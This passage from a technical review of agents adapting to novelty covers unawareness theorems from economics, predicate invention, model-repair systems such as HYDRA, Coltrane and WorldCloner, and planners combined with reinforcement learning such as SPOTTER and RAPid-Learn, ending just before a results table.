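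*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent can characterize a novelty only in terms of what it already knows. A self-driving car that meets an unknown animal might classify it as similar to a pig and react accordingly. If the car can't describe the object at all, it falls back on a sensible default response, such as slowing down, but something has to trigger that response.

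Goel and colleagues' agent also treats a failed prediction as a sign that its knowledge is incomplete. But in a footnote, they call the range of things the agent can represent "a hard limit" on the novelties it can capture, and they leave aside "growing agents" that could extend that range themselves.

### A theorem about unawareness

Economists encountered a similar problem with contracts, which people sign without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of conception. A robot with no conception of a wet hall can't ask whether the hall is wet, whereas one that only lacks information can ask but doesn't know the answer.

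The standard way to model knowledge starts with a set Ω of all possible states. An event *E*, such as the hall being wet, is the set of states in which it is true. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows *E*, *U*(*E*) is the set in which it is unaware of *E*, and ¬ means "not". *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proposes three axioms that *U* should satisfy.

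| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent unaware of *E* doesn't know *E*, and doesn't know that it doesn't know *E* | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) |
| KU introspection | The agent never knows that it is unaware of *E* | KU(E) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | An agent unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E* | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) |

KU introspection still lets people know that they must have overlooked something. It rules out only their knowing which thing it is.

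These axioms seem mild, but they conflict with an assumption called necessitation, which is that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. The proof is short. Applied to the robot, it goes:

1. Suppose that in some state the robot is unaware of the hall being wet. Call this fact *G*. By AU introspection, the robot is also unaware of *G*.
2. By plausibility, the robot doesn't know that it doesn't know *G*.
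3. By KU introspection, the robot doesn't know *G* in any state. "The robot doesn't know *G*" is therefore true in every state.
4. By necessitation, the robot must know anything that is true in every state, so it does know that it doesn't know *G*. This contradicts step 2, so the robot can't have been unaware of the wet hall.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. If we assume only that an agent knows whatever follows from the things it knows, then an agent that is unaware of one event knows nothing. If we instead assume only that an agent aware of an event can recognize an obvious truth about it, such as "if the hall is wet, then the hall is wet", then an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

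The theorem matters for planning because the usual models make the same assumption. A POMDP agent gives its whole list of states a probability of 1, which is a form of necessitation. If a designer puts "wet" and "dry" on the list, the agent can be uncertain whether the floor is wet, but it can't be unaware of the possibility.

But the theorem only limits what a certain kind of model can represent. A real robot could still notice that it keeps dropping cups. The theorem also assumes that every proposition is either true or false in every state, and that an agent that knows one proposition knows any other that is true in exactly the same states. Dekel and colleagues suggest giving up the first assumption. The standard model uses the same states as both the theorist's descriptions of the world and the agent's own, but an unaware agent's descriptions should leave something out.

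### Disputes over the axioms

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof needs the axioms to hold in every state, including states included only to represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a standard three-state model in which the axioms hold in the state that represents the actual situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state. The objection is fair, since Dekel and colleagues' own solution lets ordinary logic fail in such imagined states.

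However, Fritz and Lederman prove a new impossibility result whose axioms need to hold only in the actual state. If anyone aware of "not *E*" is aware of *E*, and anyone aware of "*E* and *F*" is aware of both *E* and *F*, then in a standard model an agent who is aware of anything is aware of everything. Whether the second condition is reasonable depends on what "aware" means. They distinguish three meanings: attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that standard models may still work for two of these.

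Whether a robot fails to attend to something or lacks the concept for it determines what has to be fixed. If the robot has a predicate for wetness that its planner never checks, the designer only has to add a check, but if it has no such predicate, someone or something has to supply one.

Other papers change the axioms. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) revises necessitation to keep the standard model. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) uses partial descriptions of the world and slightly weakens one of the other axioms. It also rejects the common definition of being unaware of something as not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it. An investor who is wrongly certain that a firm is profitable fits that definition but has obviously thought about the firm's profits. Similarly, a robot that is wrongly certain the hall is dry already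 has a term for that condition and needs a more accurate reading.

### Linked vocabularies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single set of states with several, one for each vocabulary. With two facts, whether the hall is wet and whether the robot is holding a cup, there are four vocabularies:

```
both facts:   (wet, holding)  (wet, empty)  (dry, holding)  (dry, empty)
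cup only:     (holding)  (empty)
floor only:   (wet)  (dry)
neither:      one state with no facts
```

Links run from states in richer vocabularies to states in poorer ones, leaving out whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. Both (wet, holding) and (dry, holding) lead to (holding). When the true state is (wet, holding), the robot without a term for wetness considers only (holding) possible. Of the nine states, three make "wet" true, three make it false, and three can't express it. The robot can therefore know that it is holding a cup but be unaware of the wet floor, and all three of Dekel and colleagues' axioms hold.

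The model also works for several agents with different vocabularies. Schipper describes a firm's owner who has thought of a possible lawsuit that hasn't occurred to a buyer, while the buyer has thought of a possible innovation that hasn't occurred to the owner. Each knows what the other has missed. A designer could use the model in the same way to represent what a robot has missed, which answers the theorem. But the designer has to write out the full vocabulary first, and the robot has no access to it, so the model doesn't give the robot a way to find the missing term.

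### Adding outcomes and leaving room for more

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ask what should happen to an agent's beliefs when it learns of something new. They build states from the available actions and outcomes, with each state specifying the outcome of every action. If the robot has two routes, and a cup can either arrive or break, there are 2² = 4 states. If the robot then learns that a trip can also ruin the carpet, there are three outcomes and 3² = 9 states.

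Under their rule, each old state gives up the same fraction of its probability to the five new ones. If the old states had probabilities of 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent and the new ones get 20 per cent between them, the old ones fall to 48, 16, 12 and 4, so the first is still three times as likely as the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating also preserves such ratios, but it rules states out instead of adding them. The rule lets the robot keep what it has learned about breakages, but doesn't help it discover ruined carpets. Karni and Vierø's examples include Columbus, who could have listed shipwreck, turning back and reaching India as possible outcomes, but not finding a new continent.

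Their later work, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), includes a catch-all outcome, "none of the above", in the model from the start. Suppose there are two medicines, and each can succeed, fail or have some long-term effect that nobody has imagined. Only four of the nine possible states can be fully described. The agent assigns a probability to the other five and a utility to the unknown outcome, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone excited by it. Nobody can describe the unknown outcome beforehand, so a bet can have it as a payoff only in states where it occurs. A discovery can also lower the probability of further surprises, as when exploring the Earth left fewer regions to find, or raise it, as when the structure of DNA opened up new questions.

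More recent work applies similar ideas to agents that learn. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the agent estimates how likely each action is to surprise it and assigns a single value to learning something unforeseeable. That value affects its choice only when it expects little from the outcomes it knows about. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) argues that an agent should become less confident in its understanding of the environment when it encounters a state outside its known set, because the environment has grown without any increase in the agent's knowledge.

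A catch-all lets an agent act on the possibility that its list is incomplete, which the POMDP agent in its corridor couldn't do. But it works only if the agent can detect that an outcome isn't on the list. The robot damages the carpet more with each trip, but it also delivers the cup safely, so it records "arrived". After a hundred such trips, it could reasonably conclude that surprises are rare and lower its estimate for the catch-all.

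### Inventing predicates

Research on predicate invention tries to build agents of the kind that Goel and colleagues left aside. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, start with a robot that has working skills but no predicates or operators. It tries out sequences of skills and records camera images and whether each attempt succeeded. The system looks for a new predicate in two situations:

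- One attempt at a skill succeeded and another failed, but the current model predicts success for both.
- One attempt succeeded and another failed, but the model describes the resulting changes identically.

The dropped cups are an example of the first. The robot was holding a cup and the hall was clear on both trips, but only one cup arrived. The system gives the images from both trips to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model (GPT-5 in these tests), and prompts it for a predicate that distinguishes them. If the hall is visibly wet in one image, the model might return "the floor is wet". The foundation model also labels the predicate true or false in each image. The system then learns trial operators with the new predicate and keeps the predicate only if those operators fit the whole record of attempts well enough.

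Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with five skills and 50 problems, ten of them impossible. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved or, in the last column, correctly identified as impossible.

| Source of the model | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79 | 22 | 42 |
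| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Predicates requested for all images, without contrasting pairs | 23 | 2 | 63 |

Good results in the last column can be misleading, because an agent whose model lets it plan hardly anything will also classify impossible problems correctly, as the result for random exploration suggests. But SkillWrapper did well on both the easy and the impossible problems. The poor results in the bottom row suggest that much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs of images to compare, not from the foundation model alone.

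The method assumes that the robot can tell success from failure and that a skill always has the same result in the same state. A floor that causes a drop only 60 per cent of the time would break the second assumption. Yang and colleagues also prove that the learned model's errors shrink towards zero as the robot collects more data, but the proof assumes correct labels and a fixed, finite set of candidate models, so the hypothesis limit still applies.

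This procedure would not produce a term for a ruined carpet, because every trip counts as a success and there are no failures to compare it with. Yang and colleagues observe that a skill's effect usually needs a predicate only when another skill depends on it. Leaving out other predicates is sensible for a planner, but the robot would then have no reason to describe the carpet's condition until another skill, such as vacuuming, depended on it.

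*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns predicates without relying on pairs of successes and failures. Each predicate is a short program that checks raw perception, for instance by querying a vision-language model about the image. A language model proposes candidates from recordings of the robot's activity, and a search keeps those that improve the predictions of the robot's model enough to justify a longer list of predicates. The system also learns processes that continue without the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap. In one example, a plan ends in spilled water, and the robot revises its model and succeeds on the next attempt. In five simulated environments, the learned models worked on new tasks with more objects.

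A system like this could in principle invent "the carpet is stained" without any failure, provided that the language model proposed the term and it improved the predictions. In both systems, though, new terms come from what the sensors record and from concepts that a pretrained model already has. They can extend the planner's vocabulary, but they can't overcome the sensor limit. If the water soaks into the underlay and the surface looks dry, images of the ruined carpet look the same as images of a sound one, so no predicate computed from them can distinguish the two carpets.

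## Finding and repairing the faulty part of a model

An agent that can sense and represent a change still has to work out which part of its model is now wrong. Making a new plan with the same model doesn't help, as with the locked crafting table. In Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds, the agent launches birds at pigs with a slingshot. If gravity becomes stronger and the planner still uses the old value, it keeps choosing the same angle and the birds keep falling short.

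HYDRA, the agent that Mohan and colleagues built, replans after ordinary shortfalls and changes its model only when its predictions are wrong by more than a set amount. In Polycraft, for example, a tree yields a random number of logs, and HYDRA's planner always assumes the maximum. If the agent gets too few logs, it makes a new plan to get the rest.

### How HYDRA repairs its model

HYDRA's planning model is written in PDDL+, a language for worlds that change even when the agent does nothing. Besides actions, PDDL+ has events, which happen in an instant, and processes, which continue over time. The agent can't choose events or processes, because they take effect whenever their preconditions hold. In Science Birds, launching a bird is an action, its flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event. The model describes each of these separately, so if gravity changes, the description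 of collisions can stay as it is.

Three monitors compare the agent's expectations with what happens. One looks for objects that don't fit any known type. Another uses a neural network to predict the score for each shot and measures how far off the prediction was. The third simulates the agent's plan in the model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. Its mismatch score is

C = (1/n) · Σᵢ γⁱ · ‖observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ‖

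where *n* is the length of the observed trajectory, the double bars mean the distance between two states, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Small errors build up along a trajectory, so the factor *γⁱ* gives later steps less weight. With *γ* at 0.9, an error at step 20 counts for about an eighth of its size.

Even a good model never matches the game perfectly, so the designers set a mismatch threshold for each game by hand. In CartPole++, a three-dimensional CartPole, the model is accurate and the threshold is only 0.009. The Science Birds model is much rougher, and its threshold is 10. Its mismatch score is 50 points for each pig whose fate the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's predicted maximum height.

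If the mismatch calls for a repair, HYDRA searches for one. Each permitted edit adds a fixed amount to one number in the model or subtracts it. In Science Birds the agent may change gravity in steps of 0.1, the bird's launch speed in steps of 1, and a multiplier for the pigs' health in steps of 50. The search goes like this:

1. Start with the empty repair, which leaves the model unchanged.
2. Take the most promising repair found so far and extend it by one edit, in every permitted way.
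3. Apply each extended repair to the model, simulate the same plan again, and compute the mismatch with what was observed.
4. Rank the new repairs by a weighted sum of their mismatch and their number of edits, so that simpler repairs come first.
5. Stop if the best repair has brought the mismatch below the threshold. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The number of combinations grows quickly, so Mohan and colleagues also tried a focused search, which only considers repairs that repeat one kind of edit. This assumes the change has a single cause, even if it has many effects. They borrow the argument from fault diagnosis, where two independent faults at once are much rarer than one. After the cart in CartPole++ became ten times heavier, the full search took 19 seconds to find a repair and the focused search took 1.3 seconds.

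### What HYDRA could and couldn't fix

Mohan and colleagues also used the heavier cart for their main comparison with a learning agent. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained to perfect performance before the change. After the change, HYDRA's score fell to about 40 per cent and the DQN's to about 20 per cent. HYDRA was back near 100 per cent in as few as six episodes, while a DQN that kept learning had reached only about 40 per cent after 300. HYDRA's repair raised the cart's mass in its model from 1 to 10 and changed nothing else, so a designer could see what had happened.

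The difference is large, but the comparison favours HYDRA because its designers had included the cart's mass in the list of numbers it could edit, and the DQN had no such help. The other two games had no learning baseline.

HYDRA also handled stronger pushes. When the force doubled from 10 newtons, it estimated the new force at 20 or 21. When the force quadrupled, its first repair was sometimes wrong because one episode didn't contain enough evidence, but it corrected the error using later episodes. It hardly needed to repair its model when gravity rose to 20. At a gravity of 80, the pole was impossible to control, but HYDRA kept trying to repair its model.

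In Science Birds, gravity increased after the seventh episode, which made HYDRA miss, and it did not recover fully until the 28th. The timing of the repair varied widely between the five trials. In PogoStick, the crafting task, trees began to yield two, three or five times as many logs. HYDRA corrected the number after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 because it needed fewer actions. HYDRA could discover the larger yield because its old plan already involved cutting down trees.

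The monitor that predicts scores missed many changes. In Science Birds, it had an AUC of 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 0.53 for a storm that pushes them off course and 0.55 for a blue bird that splits into five, both close to chance. The object monitor misclassified a new orange bird as a red one, though the agent could still play the level.

One level needed a different kind of response because hitting the lower pig made a platform collapse, and the rubble then blocked every shot at the other pig. HYDRA's second strategy for cases like this is to move the first task on its list to the end. It learned to shoot the other pig first. It made that harder shot only about half the time, but without the strategy it stopped winning altogether.

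### Two explanations for a short shot

A repair can match the observations and still be wrong. Suppose the agent launches a ball at 20 metres per second and 45 degrees. The distance it travels over flat ground, ignoring air resistance, is

distance = v² · sin(2θ) / g

where *v* is the launch speed, *θ* the angle and *g* gravity. With gravity at 9.8, the model predicts 40.8 metres, but the ball lands at 33.3. Either of these repairs accounts for it:

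```
stronger gravity:  20² / 12.0     = 33.3 m
slower launch:     18.07² / 9.8   = 33.3 m
```

Endless combinations of gravity and speed also fit the observation, such as gravity of 11 with a speed of 19.15. Assuming a single cause leaves only two explanations, but doesn't show which is right.

Firing again at a different angle doesn't help distinguish the two repairs, because the shape of the ball's path depends on speed and gravity only through *v*²/*g*, which is the same for both. They predict the same arc at every angle; at 45 degrees, the ball rises to 8.3 metres in both. A score like HYDRA's in Science Birds, based on the bird's greatest height and which pigs die, would rate them the same unless impact speed determined whether a pig survived.

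What separates them is time. The flight lasts

time = 2v · sin(θ) / g

which is 2.36 seconds with stronger gravity and 2.61 with a slower launch. An agent with a stopwatch could settle the question with the shot it has already made. So could one that compares positions at each moment, as HYDRA does in CartPole++. After one second, the ball should be 14.1 metres away under stronger gravity and 12.8 metres away after a slower launch.

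If the agent only fires at full power, it doesn't need to know which repair is right, because both lead it to choose the same angle. The difference matters when it fires at lower power. Suppose the slingshot has lost a fixed 1.93 metres per second of launch speed, and the agent sets it to 10 instead of 20. The ball would land at 6.6 metres, but a model with stronger gravity would predict 8.3.

An agent can sometimes recover from a novelty with the wrong explanation, as long as the task doesn't depend on the difference between that explanation and the right one. This may partly explain a surprising result from DARPA's SAIL-ON program. Holder and colleagues report that the teams' methods for characterizing novelties did not significantly improve their agents' ability to adapt.

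### Coltrane and the price of Boardwalk

An agent can also keep several explanations and use later observations to choose between them. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that represents the world as a program that computes the next state from the current one. When the program's predictions fail, the system generates slightly altered versions that would account for what it saw. This is called probabilistic program synthesis because the system also estimates how likely each altered program is to be right.

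An earlier paper, *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues), explains the method with the board game Monopoly. Suppose the price of a property called Boardwalk has doubled. The change might apply to Boardwalk alone, to properties of the same colour, to that side of the board or to the whole board. It might affect only purchase prices, or rents and building costs as well. Coltrane makes a hypothesis for each pairing of a group of properties with a group of amounts, so four groups of properties and three of amounts would give twelve hypotheses.

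The next observation can rule out many of these hypotheses at once. If a player lands on Park Place, which has the same colour as Boardwalk, and its price is normal, only the three hypotheses about Boardwalk alone remain. Changes to the board's layout are harder to identify, and Coltrane sometimes keeps thousands of hypotheses about them before it can narrow them down. There are infinitely many possible programs, so Coltrane starts with small changes and tries larger ones only when the evidence requires it.

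Coltrane plays before it has a final answer, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out possible futures in the current model. The search follows the moves that look best or that it has explored least, adds a new move, simulates how the game might continue, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. The rules of thumb that guide the search use the same prices and rents as the model, so if the rents on one group of properties rise tenfold, Coltrane starts to value those properties more.

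Loyall and colleagues tested eleven changes of their own, playing 100 games with detection on and 100 with it off for each. Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with detection on and 484 with it off. Most of the gain came from two large changes. When the red properties cost a quarter as much and earned ten times the rent, detection raised Coltrane's wins from 43 to 64, and when Boardwalk stretched over ten spaces, it raised them from 39 to 61. Detection made no statistically significant difference for any one of the other nine changes. Coltrane never detected a rise in the repair costs on certain cards.

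The more demanding test used changes that independent evaluators had chosen and kept secret. In Monopoly, Coltrane's detection score was 66 per cent, and it won 52 per cent of games after the change, compared with 50 per cent before. That is good for a four-player game, especially as Coltrane's opponents followed rules written to handle the changes. The results were worse in Polycraft, where Coltrane's detection score was 64 per cent but it made a pogo stick in only 34 per cent of the games that had been changed.

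The team's own Polycraft tests suggest one reason. Coltrane's average score fell from 173,000 to zero when the blocks in the outer wall changed to a different material, even though the change was irrelevant to the task. The planner seems to have run out of time because there were so many new blocks to form hypotheses about. Keeping many explanations is a problem if the agent can't tell which ones are worth considering. The 2025 paper reports that a later version could restore performance to its earlier level and sometimes exceed it, both in a formal external evaluation and in the team's own demonstrations.

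### What it costs to commit to one repair

In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) measured the value of keeping several possible repairs. They simulated 24 two-stage devices. Each stage accepts some settings of four switches and rejects others. The controller's model of each stage is wrong, and six observations leave several possible corrections. For each task, the controller can try one of four pairs of settings or use a backup that always works and costs 8 units. Trying a pair costs less than the backup if it succeeds, but if it fails, the controller incurs both costs.

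One controller committed to a single repair proposed by a language model. The others kept every repair that fitted the observations but differed in how they weighted them. Each controller did the same 1,536 tasks twice, first with the model reset before every task, then in sequence so that it could learn from earlier tasks.

| Weighting of the repairs | Cost of separate tasks | Cost of tasks in sequence |
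|---|---|---|
| All on the proposed repair | 9,227 | not tested |
| Half on the proposed repair, half spread evenly | 9,030 | 8,500 |
| Half on the simplest repair, half spread evenly | 9,297 | 8,503 |
| Spread evenly over all | 9,264 | 7,960 |

On separate tasks, keeping alternatives to the proposed repair saved about 2 per cent, though it did better on eight devices and worse on nine. Weighting the repairs evenly was slightly worse than committing to the proposed one.

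With learning, the even spread was clearly better than the mixtures. The proposed repair was wrong for 32 of the 48 stages. A controller that gave this repair half the weight used the backup 741 times, compared with 571 for the even spread, so it saw fewer outcomes. It exposed only 16 of the 32 mistakes, while the controller with the even spread exposed 30. Too much confidence in one repair can therefore keep an agent from taking the actions that would show the repair is wrong.

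The controller could also run tests, at a cost. Four tests per device lowered the cost of the first mixture from 8,500 to 8,069, but the even spread without tests still had a slightly lower cost. Hwang and Won point out that a test is worth running only if some result would change what the agent does next. By this rule, the agent with the slingshot shouldn't buy a stopwatch if it always fires at full power.

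These devices are small and noise-free, and listing every candidate is possible only because they have so few switches. The result about lost observations probably matters more widely, since many agents can choose whether to attempt something they expect to fail.

### Rewriting a rule after one surprise

HYDRA's edits change numbers, but a model's rules can also be wrong. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, built an agent called WorldCloner that learns its rules from experience. Each rule gives an action, the range of states in which it applies, and its effect. After every observation during learning, one of four things happens:

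- An existing rule predicted the result, so nothing changes.
- A rule has the right action and effect but its range doesn't include this state, so WorldCloner widens the range.
- A rule covers this state but predicts the wrong effect, so WorldCloner splits its range to leave the state out.
- No rule fits, so WorldCloner adds one for exactly this state.

Suppose an agent has a rule that moving forward works in columns 1 to 6 of a grid. If the agent hits a wall in column 4, WorldCloner splits the range into 1 to 3 and 5 to 6, and adds a rule that moving forward in column 4 has no effect. Widening a range is risky because the new range includes every state in between. An agent that has moved forward in columns 1 and 6 will assume it can also do so in column 4.

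Once WorldCloner has learned its task, it stops updating its rules. It resumes updating them when the same rule fails twice in a row or the same state keeps producing failed predictions. It can then correct a rule after a single observation. But a neural network chooses its actions, and that network has to be retrained, partly on real experience and partly on experience simulated with the corrected rules.

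Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2 and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has no model of the world. The table shows how many real steps each needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
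| Lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |

WorldCloner needed far less computation than DreamerV2. After the key changed, it made 1.6 million updates to its network, while DreamerV2 made 382 million. WorldCloner still took a million steps to adapt to the new key. It corrected the rule quickly, and most of the delay came from retraining the network. HYDRA avoids this delay because its planner can use a repaired model straight away.

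Like the unopened chest, the shortcut was easy to miss because agents could still succeed the old way, by going around the lava. WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react, and it found the shortcut only because its actions varied a little. DreamerV2 kept predicting that lava was deadly and never tested this by stepping on it.

### When the smallest edit is the wrong one

HYDRA and Coltrane both favor small repairs, which is sensible when there is little data. A repair that makes many changes at once can fit almost any single observation, including its noise, and it discards parts of the model that were probably still right. Loyall and colleagues also argue that a novelty in a familiar setting is usually a small change to that setting. This is a fair assumption when an experimenter has edited a few lines of a game for a test, but it is less obviously true when the novelty is a flood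 or a worn-out machine.

The "simplest repair" row in the devices experiment tests this preference directly. Giving the simplest repair half the weight did slightly worse than spreading the weight evenly on separate tasks, and about 7 per cent worse on tasks in sequence. But the experimenters had chosen the true rules independently of the faulty ones, so there was no reason to expect the right repair to be a small change. The result shows that the preference depends on an assumption about where faults come from.

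The size of a repair also depends on how the designer wrote the model. In the slingshot example, HYDRA's step sizes would require 22 edits to raise gravity from 9.8 to 12.0. Lowering the launch speed from 20 to 18 would take only two edits and would predict a landing at 33.1 metres. A search that tolerated an error of half a metre would accept the lower launch speed, even if gravity had changed instead. If the designer had let gravity change in steps of 1.1, either repair would take two edits. HYDRA did correct gravity in the Science Birds tests, so the problem doesn't always arise, but designers set the step sizes by hand, and their choices can influence which repair the search finds.

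A small repair can also account for a failure without identifying its cause. If the crafting table is locked, WorldCloner's method would add a rule that crafting at this table has no effect. That rule predicts every later failure correctly, but, like the label "abnormal", it gives the agent no reason to look for a key or to try again after somebody unlocks the table.

Some methods look for the fewest edits to a model that would allow a plan known to work, as in research by Lin, Grastien and Bercher that Hwang and Won describe. These edits can introduce a new error when the evidence includes only successful plans. Suppose an agent's model lists titanium as a precondition for making a pogo stick, and the agent watches somebody make one with platinum instead. Deleting the titanium precondition is a small repair that allows this plan, but the repaired model would wrongly predict that no metal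 is needed. A failed attempt without metal would rule out that repair, and later work by Lin and colleagues uses such counterexamples as well.

### Changes that no permitted edit can express

A search for repairs can only find those that its allowed edits can make. In PogoStick, HYDRA can change four numbers: the yields from trees, platinum ore, diamond ore and saplings. None of these can represent a fence, a thief or a lock. Mohan and colleagues name this as a main limitation, along with the need to choose the numbers, step sizes and thresholds by hand. They plan to let HYDRA add and remove preconditions, effects and whole actions, though that would make the search much larger.

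HYDRA may fail to find a repair if none of its edits can explain a change. The published search stops only when the mismatch falls below the threshold, so in practice it also needs a time limit. Running out of time at least suggests that the list of edits is missing something. A wrong edit that reduces the mismatch is worse. For example, in the *NovelGym* variant where logs sometimes land elsewhere in the field, HYDRA could lower the number of logs it expects from a tree. Its predictions would then match its inventory better, but it would plan to cut down more trees instead of picking up the logs on the ground.

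More flexible methods also have limits. WorldCloner can write new rules, but only about features it already observes and actions it already has. Hwang and Won's controller considers only rules about the device's four switches. If a fifth switch mattered, the same settings of those four would sometimes work and sometimes fail, and soon none of the candidate rules would fit. This would clearly show that the list of rules was incomplete, but the controller would have no way to add the missing switch.

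Some changes require an action the agent has never taken, such as putting out the burning crafting table in *NovelGym*. If the agent's model has no operator for that action, the agent needs a new one, but HYDRA can only adjust how many logs, diamonds, saplings and blocks of platinum it expects to collect.

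## Learning new actions when planning fails

To put out a burning crafting table, an agent has to find out what spraying water does and when it works. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, describe a pogo-stick agent that tries to infer the uses of a new object from rules it already has, and gives up if it still can't find a plan. They acknowledge that the agent can infer that a new axe is a material object it can probably pick up, but has to experiment to learn that the axe breaks things nothing else will.

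Reinforcement learning is one way to run such experiments. The agent tries actions and, over many attempts, learns a policy that earns more reward.

### The size of the gap

Suppose an agent has six low-level actions and a task takes twenty steps. There are 6²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.7 quadrillion. If a planner can handle sixteen of the steps, the agent has to search only 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences for the other four. At ten random tries a second, finding one particular four-step sequence would take about two minutes on average, while finding one particular twenty-step sequence would take more than eleven million years.

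These figures exaggerate the difference, because a task usually has many solutions and a learner soon stops guessing at random. But an agent that earns reward only at the goal has nothing to learn from until it first gets there, so the number of steps it must first get right by chance matters a great deal. To learn only the missing part of the plan, the agent also needs to know where that part starts and how to recognize when it is complete, and a planner can help with both.

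### When the planner finds no plan

*SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2020) puts an agent in a grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. In the first puzzle, the agent must pick up a key and unlock the door. In the second, a ball blocks the door. In the third, the ball is still there, but the goal is a green square in the far room.

The planning model describes positions only in relation to objects, such as "the agent is facing the key". It has an operator for putting the ball down but no terms for individual cells, so the planner can't tell whether the ball will still block the door afterwards. It therefore finds no plan for the second puzzle. SPOTTER then works as follows:

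1. The agent explores with low-level actions that the planning model leaves out, such as moving forward one cell. After each move, the planner checks for a plan from the new state.
2. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball aside. The planner now finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.
3. The agent works backwards through this plan to find the least that must hold before each action. Before the first one, for example, its hands must be free and nothing may block the door. Each such set of conditions becomes a subgoal.
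4. A separate learner for each subgoal receives a reward of 1 when the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. All the learners share the same experience.
5. When a learner's policy works well enough from conditions that the planner can reach, the agent adds an operator to its model. The starting conditions become the preconditions, the subgoal becomes the effects and the policy becomes the executor.

The learners use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates *q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the learner updates the table:

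q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

*r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate *α* was 0.1, and *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.99. A state's value is its highest entry in the table. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the subgoal, that value is above 0.9 when the policy gets there within eleven actions.

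To choose preconditions, the agent starts with the full description of a state that the planner can reach. It compares this with states it has visited and keeps only the facts they share, as long as the average value of all matching states stays above 0.9. The first results can be very specific. Sarathy and colleagues print one operator with about 145 preconditions, abridged here in plainer notation:

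```
MOVE THE BALL ASIDE
  preconditions:  agent holds the key
                  door is locked
                  agent faces object 15
                  agent is in the same room as object 13
                  ... and about 140 others
  effects:        agent faces the ball, with its hands free
                  door is locked and not blocked
                  key and door are in the agent's room
  unknown:        everything else
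```

Facing object 15 presumably has little to do with moving a ball, but the agent had not yet seen enough to drop the condition. The operators become more general as the agent gains experience. When Sarathy and colleagues let the agent keep learning for 50,000 episodes (separate attempts at the puzzle), one learner produced 9,049 versions of its operator. Later versions with fewer preconditions replaced almost all of them.

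In the main test, the agent had 10,000 episodes on the first puzzle, 20,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third. It earned more reward than three Q-learning agents, two of which could use the same hand-written executors. The main reason to turn a policy into an operator is that the agent can reuse it when the goal changes. The goal was different in the third puzzle, but the agent planned with its new operator from the start without learning anything more.

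The other agents took 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to converge, but they eventually overtook SPOTTER. Splitting a task into subgoals can rule out the most efficient route, and the hand-written executors weren't optimal either. For a single task that never changes, plain reinforcement learning may therefore perform better given enough training.

### When the plan fails partway

SPOTTER's planner could detect, before the agent acted, that something was missing. But if trees suddenly require an axe, the old model still produces a plan, and the problem appears only when the agent strikes a tree. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case in a version of the pogo-stick task.

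When an operator's effects fail to appear, RAPid-Learn creates a smaller learning problem around it. Each episode begins with the agent carrying out its plan up to the failed operator. It then has 300 steps to reach a state where either the operator's intended effects hold or it can skip ahead in the plan. In one test, for example, trees no longer yield logs, but the agent can scrape planks directly from them. It can then skip the step of crafting logs into planks. The rewards are:

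```
+1000   the agent reaches such a state, and the planner finds a plan from it
 −350   the agent reaches such a state, but no plan remains
   −1   any other step
```

The penalty of 350 discourages fixes that ruin the rest of the task, such as using up the wood on extra sticks.

The agent uses its old model to guide learning in two ways. It lists the objects and actions that the model lacks, and in up to 30 per cent of episodes it first plans a route to one of the new objects. When it explores, it also favours the new actions and the action that failed. Once it has learned a reliable policy, it stores the policy as an executor and runs it whenever the same operator fails again.

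The table shows the average number of steps each agent needed to adapt and, in brackets, its success rate afterwards. "Retrained network" is a learning agent that mastered the original task and continued training after the change.

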